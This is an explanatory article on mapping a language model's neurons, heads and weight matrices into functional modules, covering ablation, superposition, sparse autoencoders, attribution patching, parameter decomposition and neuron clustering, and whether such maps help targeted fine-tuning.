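# Mapping a language model's components into functional modules, and using the map to guide fine-tuning

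## What a functional map of a language model is and what it is for

A functional map of a language model divides the model's internal parts into groups and assigns each group a role, such as arithmetic or translation. Researchers draw these maps to find out how a trained model organises its abilities. Many also hope to use them in further training, by changing only the parts responsible for one skill. Maps of the brain, which show areas for vision and speech, inspired the idea.

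A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over a vast quantity of text until the predictions improve. The developers know the model's layout in full detail, but because they do not choose the weights by hand, they know very little about which part does what.

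### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. A layer can use it to pass information to a later one even if dozens of others lie between them, which is one reason why parts that work together need not be next to each other.

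A layer consists of an attention half and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention half has several heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from one token to another. For example, at the word "she" in a story, a head may bring over information about the woman named two lines earlier. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up, so a researcher can treat each head as a separate component. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

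Much of the research uses the Llama models, whose weights Meta released publicly. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the seven weight matrices in a Llama-style layer. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine how strongly a head draws on each token, the value matrix determines what information it takes from those tokens, and the output matrix determines how the result enters the residual stream. The other three matrices, gate, up and down, make up the MLP. Gate and up each turn the vector into a longer one. The model multiplies the two results number by number, and the down matrix shortens the product to the stream's width.

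*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives the MLP of the Llama family as a single formula, and writing out its matrix product splits it into a sum over MLP neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the down matrix, and SiLU is a fixed function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. For each token, the neuron adds $d_i$ multiplied by its activation, $a_i(x)$, to the stream, so it adds almost nothing when the activation is near zero.

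The number of parts depends on which kind one counts. *FlashFormer* (2025) gives the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards: 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons, and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. Together, the layers contain 224 weight matrices, 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has 12,288 weights.

The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the model's error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training consists of many small steps in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It normally changes all the weights, but an engineer can freeze most of them and train only a chosen set. Ablation means switching off a part of the model, or replacing its activation with a neutral value, and observing how the output changes. Gradients and ablation can identify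 different parts as important, because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change while ablation measures the effect of a large one.

Ablation can show that a group of components is necessary for a function, sufficient for it, or specific to it. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know who makes the desserts. If she sends the two pastry cooks home for an evening and no desserts come out, they are necessary for desserts. If she keeps them but sends the grill cooks home, and the desserts arrive as usual, the pastry cooks are sufficient, at least in a kitchen that lacks only the grill cooks. Their role is specific to desserts if other dishes, such as the steaks, are fine on their night off. Specificity matters because the dishwasher is also necessary for desserts, but without him the kitchen soon stops producing everything else too.

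### Three meanings of "module"

The word "module" has at least three senses in this literature, and papers slide between them.

In the first sense, a module is a part that the designers built, such as a layer or a weight matrix. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses the word this way and calls groups of these modules "communities". In the second sense, a module is a group of densely connected parts, with strong weights inside the group and weak ones leading out. One can find such a group from the weights alone. In the third sense, a module is a group of parts that together serve one function, and one has to observe the network's behaviour to tell whether a group qualifies.

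A functional map shows modules in the third sense, and "module" has that meaning from here on. A "unit" is any part being grouped, whatever its size. The senses of "module" need not coincide. An attention head is a designed part but may take part in several jobs, a dense cluster of weights may have no job that a person could name, and the units behind one skill may be scattered over many layers. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes structures that humans defined from groups that formed during training. It argues that ordinary training adjusts the whole network at once without assigning a specialty to any designed part, so there is no reason to expect specialisation to follow the designers' boundaries.

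### Why a coarse map

Whole-model tests are the standard way to find out what a language model can do. A score on a mathematics benchmark measures how well the model does mathematics, but it does not show where in the network that ability lies or whether the same weights are also used for programming.

At the other extreme, a researcher can study neurons one at a time. But even the 8-billion-parameter Llama has nearly half a million neurons, and many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that both neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, and concludes that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components.

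Modules would sit between these scales, few enough to list and each large enough to have a recognisable job. Grouping alone does not remove the ambiguity. If a neuron is used for both French and chess, a map that puts every neuron into exactly one group has to omit one of those roles, and a map that allows overlap loses some of the clean separation that made the idea attractive.

The practical hope is to find the module for a skill and train only that module, leaving the model's other skills unchanged. Xiao and colleagues argue that updating one part should take less computation or data than retraining the whole model, and that freezing everything else may limit unwanted damage to other capabilities. They also mention a safety benefit: developers who could quickly locate the parts behind an undesired behaviour, such as offensive answers to manipulative prompts, could correct those parts alone.

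Getting from a trained model to that result takes five steps.

1. Choose the units: weight matrices, heads, neurons, or features that a second network extracts from the activations.
2. Group the units, for example by which of them are active together.
3. Name each group by finding the skill or kind of input it goes with.
4. Test the name, usually by ablation, for necessity, sufficiency and specificity.
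5. Intervene, by training or removing a chosen group.

The first four are close to what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, in which a researcher breaks the network into components, proposes a role for each and then checks the proposal. Sharkey and colleagues also describe the opposite route, where a researcher starts from a concept and searches for the components that correspond to it. Naming then comes before grouping, and the search can only find modules for skills that somebody thought to look for.

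The five steps rest on two separate claims. The first is that a trained model contains modules, which are groups of units that serve one function and have little effect on others. The second is that knowing the modules improves training. The second does not follow from the first, because ablation locates the units that carry a skill in the current model, whereas fine-tuning needs the units whose adjustment would best change the skill, and these may be different units. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2023 result on factual knowledge by Peter Hase and co-workers, in which causal tests identified the layers that carried a fact, but editing those layers worked no better for changing the fact than editing other layers.

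Bhandari and colleagues tested the second claim for broader skills on three models of the Llama 2 generation. They compared fine-tuning the weight matrices that their map linked to a skill with fine-tuning a random set of the same size and fine-tuning all the matrices. Training the mapped group changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over the random set, and training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The comparison with the random set matters because a gain over the model before fine-tuning would show only that training some of the weights helps. The mapped groups came from one method, so a better map might do better.

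### From clustered weights to "bricks"

The early work concerned connections and ignored function. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported that trained networks often divide into clusters more easily than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, while conceding that they remain "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, developed the measurement. They drew each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and had an algorithm divide the points into twelve groups $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$. The quality of the division was its normalised cut:

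$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term divides the total strength of the links that leave group $i$ by the total strength of all links of the group's neurons, which gives the share of the group's connection strength that leads outside it. The sum cannot exceed 12, and low values mean tight groups. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

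Any uneven distribution of weights produces some clustering, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured clustering again. Large image classifiers were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied with how they were trained. In one experiment related to function, the team trained some networks to add up the classes of two side-by-side pictures, a task that rewards processing each half separately, and trained others on pairs of the same class. The networks trained to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. All of these were image networks, and the measure doesn't show what any cluster does.

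Work on language models started from neurons' activity instead of their connections. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied T5, a Google language model whose MLP neurons output exactly zero when their input is negative. In a fine-tuned version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The team counted how often neurons fired together, used the counts to divide each MLP into groups of 32 neurons, and trained a small router to predict which groups an input would need. The result works like a mixture-of-experts model, which has separate sub-networks ("experts") from the start and uses only some of them for each input. The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of the MLP weights.

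The paper's baseline with arbitrary groups lets us estimate how much of the saving comes from the grouping. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full model scored 89.5. Using a fifth of the neurons, it scored 87.5 with groups of neurons that fire together and 84.1 with arbitrary groups and the same kind of router. So the groups reflect real structure in the network, but most of the saving comes from having few neurons active at a time. In a small T5, the router selected some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%, so the busy groups seem more general-purpose than specialized.

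Grouping neurons that fire together into "experts" doesn't show what each group does. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. They wrote 576 yes-or-no problems in three families: telling apart two senses of a word, recognising true facts, and performing tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each problem, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer, then tested whether these neurons were concentrated in particular experts more than chance would predict. In T5, 12.0% of experts had such a concentration for the task family, compared with 0.7% when the team grouped neurons at random. For word senses, the figures were 33.8% and 25.2%, which is much weaker evidence for the grouping.

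The same paper also covers pretraining, the initial long training on general text. The ranking of experts by function had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, and the ranking of single neurons only after about 75%. The division of functions among experts seems to form before the finer division among neurons.

Its ablation tests are harder to interpret. Adding random noise to about 3% of T5's experts, those that best predicted the answers on four tasks, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. The model therefore needed these experts, but accuracy also fell on five datasets that had not been used to select them, so the test does not isolate a module for any one task. For Switch Transformer, a model with built-in experts, the team restricted which experts the model could use in the last four layers and then fine-tuned it. It averaged 74.45 over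 seven tasks with only the task-related experts available, 72.78 with an equal number of unrelated experts, and 73.23 with no restriction. The gap of less than two points between related and unrelated experts suggests that fine-tuning can largely make up for the loss of the task-related ones, which would weaken the case for training a skill by training its module.

T5 is an older model, and the grouping method relied on neurons that output exact zeros, which the gated neurons in Llama models do not. In a 2024 proposal, Xiao and colleagues extended the question to newer models and introduced terms for discussing it. A "brick" is a group of neurons with a specific function, and it can be as small as one neuron or as large as an entire model. Emergent bricks form during pretraining, while customized bricks, such as a small plug-in for a new task, are trained afterwards and added to the model.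 A "configurable foundation model" would be a collection of bricks with four operations: selecting the bricks needed for an instruction, combining bricks, updating one brick in isolation, and adding new ones.

The proposal came with an experiment on two comparable models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The researchers took 1,000 instructions for each of seven functions: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its average activation separated the instructions for one function from the rest. Then they set the top-scoring 5% of neurons for a function to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual text. In most cases, perplexity increased most for the function whose neurons they had removed. The two clear exceptions were the knowledge neurons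 in Llama and the translation neurons in Mistral, whose removal significantly raised perplexity for every other function. The researchers suspect that the selection included neurons that are active on almost any input.

This is better evidence of specificity than the T5 work offers, since it compares the damage across seven functions. It is not yet a map, because Xiao and colleagues picked the top neurons for each function separately and left sorting neurons into distinct groups to future research. They also only switched neurons off, and did not test whether an engineer could train one brick without affecting the others.

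## Choosing the units and measuring which ones work together

Every functional map starts from a list of units, and the choice of unit limits how fine the map can be. Units can be parts of the architecture, such as weight matrices, attention heads and MLP neurons, but researchers can also learn new ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Parameter decomposition breaks the weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the originals.

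| Unit | Number | Preparation | Weights that belong to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | 224 in Llama-2-7B | none | the whole matrix |
| Attention head | 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B | none | a slice of each attention matrix |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B | none | two rows and a column |
| SAE feature | 32,768 per autoencoder in a public set for Llama 3.1 8B | train an autoencoder for each layer | none |
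| Parameter component | about 10,000 in use in a model with 67 million weights | decompose the whole model | a pattern spread over one matrix |

Weight matrices take the least compute to study, because a researcher has only 224 units to ablate one by one. But a gate matrix in Llama 3.1 8B holds about 59 million weights and helps process every token. If removing it ruins arithmetic, the researcher still can't tell which of its neurons did the arithmetic. Neurons give a much finer map but require about 2,000 times as many ablations.

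### Superposition

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons. It does so by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics, and the network uses these patterns:

$$\text{French} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{chess} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{tax law} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

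A later layer can detect a topic by multiplying the activations by the topic's pattern and adding up the results. On a text about chess, this gives 1 for chess and −0.5 for the other two topics, and a function that sets negative values to zero then removes the false readings. On a text about both French and chess, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and French and chess each get only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well when the topics rarely occur together.

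Both neurons here have more than one function. Ablating the first eliminates French and also weakens chess and tax law from 1 to 0.75, so the label "the French neuron" would be incomplete.

Superposition matters less for weight matrices, because they mix so many functions anyway. Attention heads have a related problem, since several heads can share one computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) examines a small model in which one head directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It reports that a single pair of parameter components drives attention to recent tokens in most heads of that layer, and that the previous-token head also helps to track punctuation. A map that used heads as units would have to split one function across several heads and assign several functions to this head.

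SAEs are meant to undo superposition. The autoencoder multiplies the activations by one matrix to get a much longer vector, keeps only a few of its entries active, and multiplies these by another matrix to rebuild the original activations. In the example above, a good autoencoder would replace the two neurons with three features, one per topic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks. The rebuilt activations are inexact, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Broad features tend to split into narrower ones. Using autoencoders to follow a model through training also takes extra computation.

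Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons are the worse unit. The model had to choose the verb that agrees with a subject, such as "are" for "The parents" and "is" for "The parent". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated contribution, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating just those neurons removed almost all of it. Circuits of SAE features were about as small. Earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by measuring the MLP's output, after the down matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

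A small circuit does not prove that its neurons are specialised. Verb agreement in template sentences is a narrow task, and each of the 200 neurons may also contribute to other tasks.

SAE features also did poorly in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate functions inside models. One test was to find the part of the residual stream that holds a given piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers replaced that part with its value from another question and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, the prediction held 69% of the time with selected raw coordinates of the stream and 55% with selected SAE features. Directions trained for the test reached 74%. The raw coordinates are not MLP neurons, so the result is stronger evidence against SAEs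 than for neurons.

### Four measures of relatedness

Co-activation measures how often two units are both active when the model runs on a large body of text. It takes less compute than other ways of relating units, but it can pick up a shared topic instead of a shared computation. In a collection of court judgments, for example, one neuron might help close the brackets in case citations while another helps predict legal terms. Both would be active in the same documents, yet removing one might have no effect on the other.

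A unit can also be active without influencing the output. Braun and colleagues describe a component that responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs but usually matters only after words like "it" or "there". The component belongs to a query matrix, so it affects attention only if an earlier token activates a matching component in the key matrix. Because the two are active on different tokens, counting units that are active on the same token can miss that they work together. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their own clustering method has this limitation.

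Attribution measures a unit's effect on the answer. The most direct method is activation patching. A researcher prepares two inputs that call for different answers, runs the model on one, replaces a single unit's activation with its value from the other and records how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for each unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the formula for MLP neurons:

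$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}\right)\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on each input, and $S$ is the task score, typically how much more strongly the model favours the right answer than the wrong one. The gradient is the change in score per unit of activation.

For example, suppose two neurons both have a gradient of 0.4. Neuron A's activation is 0.5 on the altered input and 2.0 on the original, so its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Neuron B's activation is 4.9 on the altered input and 5.0 on the original, so its attribution is (5.0 − 4.9) × 0.4 = 0.04. Neuron B is far more active, but neuron A contributes 15 times as much to the difference between the two answers.

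Neuron B may still be essential for handling either sentence. Attribution covers only what differs between the inputs, so the choice of altered input largely defines the task. Mueller and colleagues describe a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone. If the altered sentence replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers Mary to a random name, which is a different task from preferring Mary to John.

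The formula gives one number per neuron, so relating two neurons takes a further step. One option is to calculate attributions for many tasks and group neurons whose attributions rise and fall together. Another is to use a later unit's activation as the score. The formula then estimates how much an earlier unit influences the later one. Braun and colleagues do this while blocking the gradient through all other components to isolate direct influence.

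A unit's importance under pruning is how much performance on a task drops when the unit is removed. Bhandari and colleagues built their map from these importance scores. The scores can show that a task needs a unit, but two units that the same task needs may do unrelated work. A unit may also look unimportant because another unit takes over when it is removed.

Pruning can also make the remaining units look more self-sufficient than they are. Braun and colleagues studied a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". When they kept only six selected components, the probability rose to 0.895. The six are enough to predict "her", but the probability is higher than the full model's partly because pruning removed components that favour other words. When the team used an optimiser to find the most damaging way to partially restore the removed components,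 the probability fell below 0.0005. When they kept 150 components instead of six, the same attack reduced it only to 0.443.

The last measure, connection strength, is computed from the weights alone, without any text, so a shared topic can't be mistaken for a connection. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the products $d_i \cdot g_j$ and $d_i \cdot u_j$ show how strongly an earlier neuron $i$, which writes along $d_i$, can act directly on a later neuron $j$, which reads through $g_j$ and $u_j$. But a strong connection has no effect if the earlier neuron is never active when the later one matters, and the products leave out indirect routes through other layers.

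Weights and activity work best together. Braun and colleagues used the weights to search the key matrix for partners of the "to be" component, to explain why it matters only some of the time. They found two strong partners, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there". They then used attention patterns on real sentences to confirm that the pairs detect phrases like "it is" and "there is".

### When the linear estimate fails

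Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same while the activation changes. Suppose that the gradient for neuron A is 0.4 when its activation is 0.5 but falls steadily to 0.1 by the time the activation reaches 2.0. The average gradient is 0.25, so the true effect is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the estimate of 0.6 is too high by more than half. Neuron B moves such a short distance that the same curvature hardly matters. In general, for a change of size $\delta$,

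$$S(z+\delta) - S(z) = S'(z)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}S''(z)\,\delta^2 + \cdots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term, which it drops, grows with the square of the change, so the estimates are most prone to error for the units that respond most strongly to the contrast.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution estimates with real activation patching on 14 model-task pairs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution, low enough to be left out of a circuit.

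Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the unit's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, so corrections based on the unit alone do not work. Zhang and Wang calculate the second term of the formula with one additional backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. This cut the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but on one task with very large changes it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to correct in several smaller steps.

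When Zhang and Wang measured neurons after the activation function, as functional maps normally do, the correction improved the estimates by only 2% to 7%. They take this as a sign that such estimates are already close to linear. That would help maps of neurons, but it is somewhat at odds with their main finding, because a neuron feeds the same later layers wherever it is measured.

A high ratio of the second term to the first can be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. The ratio is 0.375 for neuron A in the example and 0.025 for neuron B. In a test on a small model, flagging every unit with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Flagged units are therefore worth checking with activation patching, since discarding them would lose many good estimates.

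*MIB* tests localization methods more broadly. For each method, Mueller and colleagues kept the highest-ranked parts of a model, replaced the activations of the rest with those from an altered input, and compared the result with the full model. They repeated this for many different numbers of parts kept and averaged the difference from the full model. A score of 0 is perfect, and a random selection scores about 0.7. Attribution patching scored between 0.01 and 0.18 when it ranked connections between components. It scored between 0.28 and 0.69 when it ranked the components themselves, and on grade-school science questions in Llama 3.1 it barely beat random selection. Ranking components scored worse partly because the benchmark counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing connections.

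Han and colleagues cite the benchmark as confirmation that attribution patching approximates interventions that need more compute well. But the benchmark's strongest scores are for connections, and Han and colleagues use the method to rank neurons.

More exact measurement did not always help. On the sentences about Mary and John in the Qwen-2.5 model, actual activation patching of connections scored 0.49, worse than the estimate's 0.15 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method, which is slow, may have done worse because it was run on fewer examples. They also point out that both methods test one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The search for modules has the same limitation, because units that can compensate for one another can look unimportant until all of them are removed.

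The best method on average in the 2025 benchmark was a variant with integrated gradients, which samples the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues have since reported better results from RelP, a method that treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear when calculating gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and it produced the circuit of 200 neurons.

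### From units to trainable weights

Fine-tuning changes weights, so a map can guide it only if each unit corresponds to weights that an engineer can unfreeze. A weight matrix trivially meets this condition. A head in a standard attention layer has its own slice of each of the four attention matrices. An MLP neuron has its own row in the gate and up matrices and its own column in the down matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 200 neurons for verb agreement would have at most 2.5 million weights in total, about 0.03% of the model.

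Even when we can identify the weights that help represent a topic, we may not be able to change them without affecting other topics. In the example with three topics, the first neuron's weights help represent all three. Training them on French would also change how the model represents chess and tax law, even if every other weight were frozen.

An SAE feature may represent a single concept, such as French, but it is a direction in the activations, and the weights that define it belong to the autoencoder. Many neurons and heads in different layers of the model may contribute to that direction. An engineer can strengthen the feature while the model runs by adding the direction to the activations, but no specific set of rows and columns in the model's weight matrices corresponds to the feature and could be unfrozen for fine-tuning.

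### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to get units that have one role each and also consist of the model's own weights. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, recovered known mechanisms mainly in toy models. Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

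$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each component $c$ has a read direction $V_c$ and a write direction $U_c$. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector with $V_c$, multiplies $U_c$ by the result, and adds this to the output. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of the components, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

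Many different sums give the same matrix, so training has to find a meaningful one. A second network predicts how important each component is for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few components are important at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant components are partly or fully removed, in any combination. Some combinations are chosen at random, and others are chosen by an optimiser to change the output as much as possible. This rules out decompositions with a separate component for every input, because unimportant components that weren't fully removed would change the output.

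The team split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important for each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets. Allowing up to four times as many components did not increase the number in use, whereas comparable methods that decompose activations kept splitting their features as their size increased.

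The decomposition leaves out much of what the model does. With only the important components in place, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails when an optimiser has enough steps to choose which components marked as unimportant to remove. Braun and colleagues measured the divergence between the predictions of the decomposed and original models, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 with 20 optimiser steps and 40.2 with 320, so some components marked as unimportant matter in combination. The model is also about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and it is unclear whether the method can scale that far.

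One experiment tested whether the components are useful for changing a model. The team picked a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon and replaced its write direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen matrices, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on 10 examples did better on nearby words but worse on the rest of the data.

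The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few components devoted to them, so the test favoured the manual edit. Ordinary training still did better when it had enough examples. The experiment also differs from targeted fine-tuning because the researchers did not train the chosen component. Braun and colleagues propose combining the two approaches with an adapter that can use only the read or write directions of selected components, but they did not test it.

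## Grouping units without deciding the functions in advance

Searching for the neurons behind a named skill works poorly if the model's divisions do not match people's names for skills. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Sheridan Feucht and co-workers that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B add numbers and also help to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. A search for "arithmetic" could find these neurons and still miss much of what they do. The alternative is to group units by how they behave, then work out what each group does. Researchers have tried this with three quite different algorithms.

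### Dividing the neurons and the inputs together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group a model's MLP neurons and a collection of texts at the same time. They build a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average activation over the text's tokens, ignoring the sign. They rescale every row to the same mean and spread so that a few very active neurons don't dominate the result. An algorithm then splits the neurons and the texts into $K$ groups each, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts. The aim is for each group of neurons to be most active on the texts it is paired with.

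The algorithm looks for the split with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{A} \times B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k m_k}}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, and module $k$ has $n_k$ neurons and $m_k$ texts. $B$ is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, counted in neuron-text pairs, so even one tiny module lowers it sharply. Without $B$, the algorithm could get a high average activation from one huge module and several trivial ones.

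Suppose there are four neurons and four texts, and leave out the rescaling. Neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 on texts 1 and 2, neurons 3 and 4 have an activation of 1 on texts 3 and 4, and all other activations are 0. The right split puts neurons 1 and 2 with texts 1 and 2 in one module, and neurons 3 and 4 with texts 3 and 4 in the other. Every neuron-text pair within a module has an activation of 1. Each module has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, so $B$ = 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4, and the score is 1 × 4 = 4. A mixed split, with neurons 1 and 3 and texts 1 and 3 in one module, is just as balanced, but half of the pairs within its modules have an activation of 0, so it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.

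A real model has too many possible splits to check them all, so Yu and colleagues start from a rough grouping, such as one from a standard clustering method, and improve it step by step. The algorithm takes one neuron at a time, calculates the score with that neuron in each of the $K$ modules, and moves it to the module with the highest score. Then it does the same for the texts, and it repeats both passes until nothing moves. Suppose neuron 2 is in the wrong module and everything else is in the right one. The average activation is 0.75 and $B$ is 3, so the score is 2.25. Moving neuron 2 to the right module raises the score to 4.

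The procedure can also stop before finding the right split. In the mixed split, moving any single neuron or text lowers the score from 2 to 1.5, so the algorithm would stop there. On a real model, the result may therefore depend on the starting point.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared it with five standard clustering methods. It scored highest for every model and every number of modules. With ten modules in the largest model, it scored 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best alternative and 13.1 million for k-means, which groups items around average points. This is unsurprising because the other methods do not try to maximise this score. The k-means modules had almost the same average activation (0.64, against 0.70 for Yu and colleagues' method), and k-means scored lower mainly because its modules were uneven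 in size.

In a second, more independent test, the team trained a simple classifier to predict from each module's average activation on a text whether the text was about coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics or writing. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative grouping and about 14% for guessing. The modules therefore carry information about the kind of text, but ordinary clustering captures most of it too.

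The test texts may also make the modules look more distinct than they are. The algorithm was not given the seven categories, but the team used them to choose the data, taking equal numbers of instructions from each category and only instructions that clearly belonged to one. This would have excluded a request to translate a poem and explain its grammar. The modules might be much less distinct on ordinary requests that mix categories.

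To name the modules, the team gave another language model the texts that activated each module most strongly and asked what those texts had in common. With ten modules, the labels for the 3-billion-parameter model included "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With twenty, there were narrower programming modules, such as "Code Analysis & Debugging", and separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues call this a hierarchy, but they ran the algorithm separately for each number of modules, and their evidence is a comparison of labels and plots. A stronger test would count how many of the programming module's neurons are also in the narrower programming modules.

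Some of the labels do not describe an ability. In an example with five modules, one was labeled "Short, Direct Queries" and another "Non-English Language Content". In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons for direct queries are concentrated in the first few layers, where they may just respond to the wording or length of the prompt. Averaging over a whole text makes it hard to tell such surface features from skills, for the same reason that it can be hard to tell a shared topic from a shared computation by counting co-activation. Ablation could help to separate them, but Yu and colleagues report no ablation tests. They have therefore divided neurons by the kinds of text that activate them, and it is still unclear whether the model needs a given module for the skill in its label.

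### Separating mixed signals

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, took their method from brain imaging. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, and each measurement mixes the activity of several networks. Neuroscientists separate them with independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the measurements $X$ as weighted sums of hidden signals $S$:

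$$X = AS$$

The weights in $A$ show how strongly each hidden signal contributes to each measurement.

Suppose that two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, vary independently, and that three units have the activations $s_1$, $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_2$. ICA is given only the three activations. It first removes the correlations between them and gives them equal variance. A sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the separate signals do, so ICA then searches for the combinations of units whose values look least like one. This recovers the two signals and each unit's weight for each signal. A threshold removes the small weights, and the units that remain for each signal form a "functional network", Liu and colleagues' term for a module. The second unit has a large weight for both signals, so it belongs to both networks.

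The units the team recorded are the outputs of the down matrix, not MLP neurons in the sense used so far. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 768 of these outputs in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 units in total. They are probably not the best place to look for small modules, given the much larger circuits that Arora and colleagues found with such outputs.

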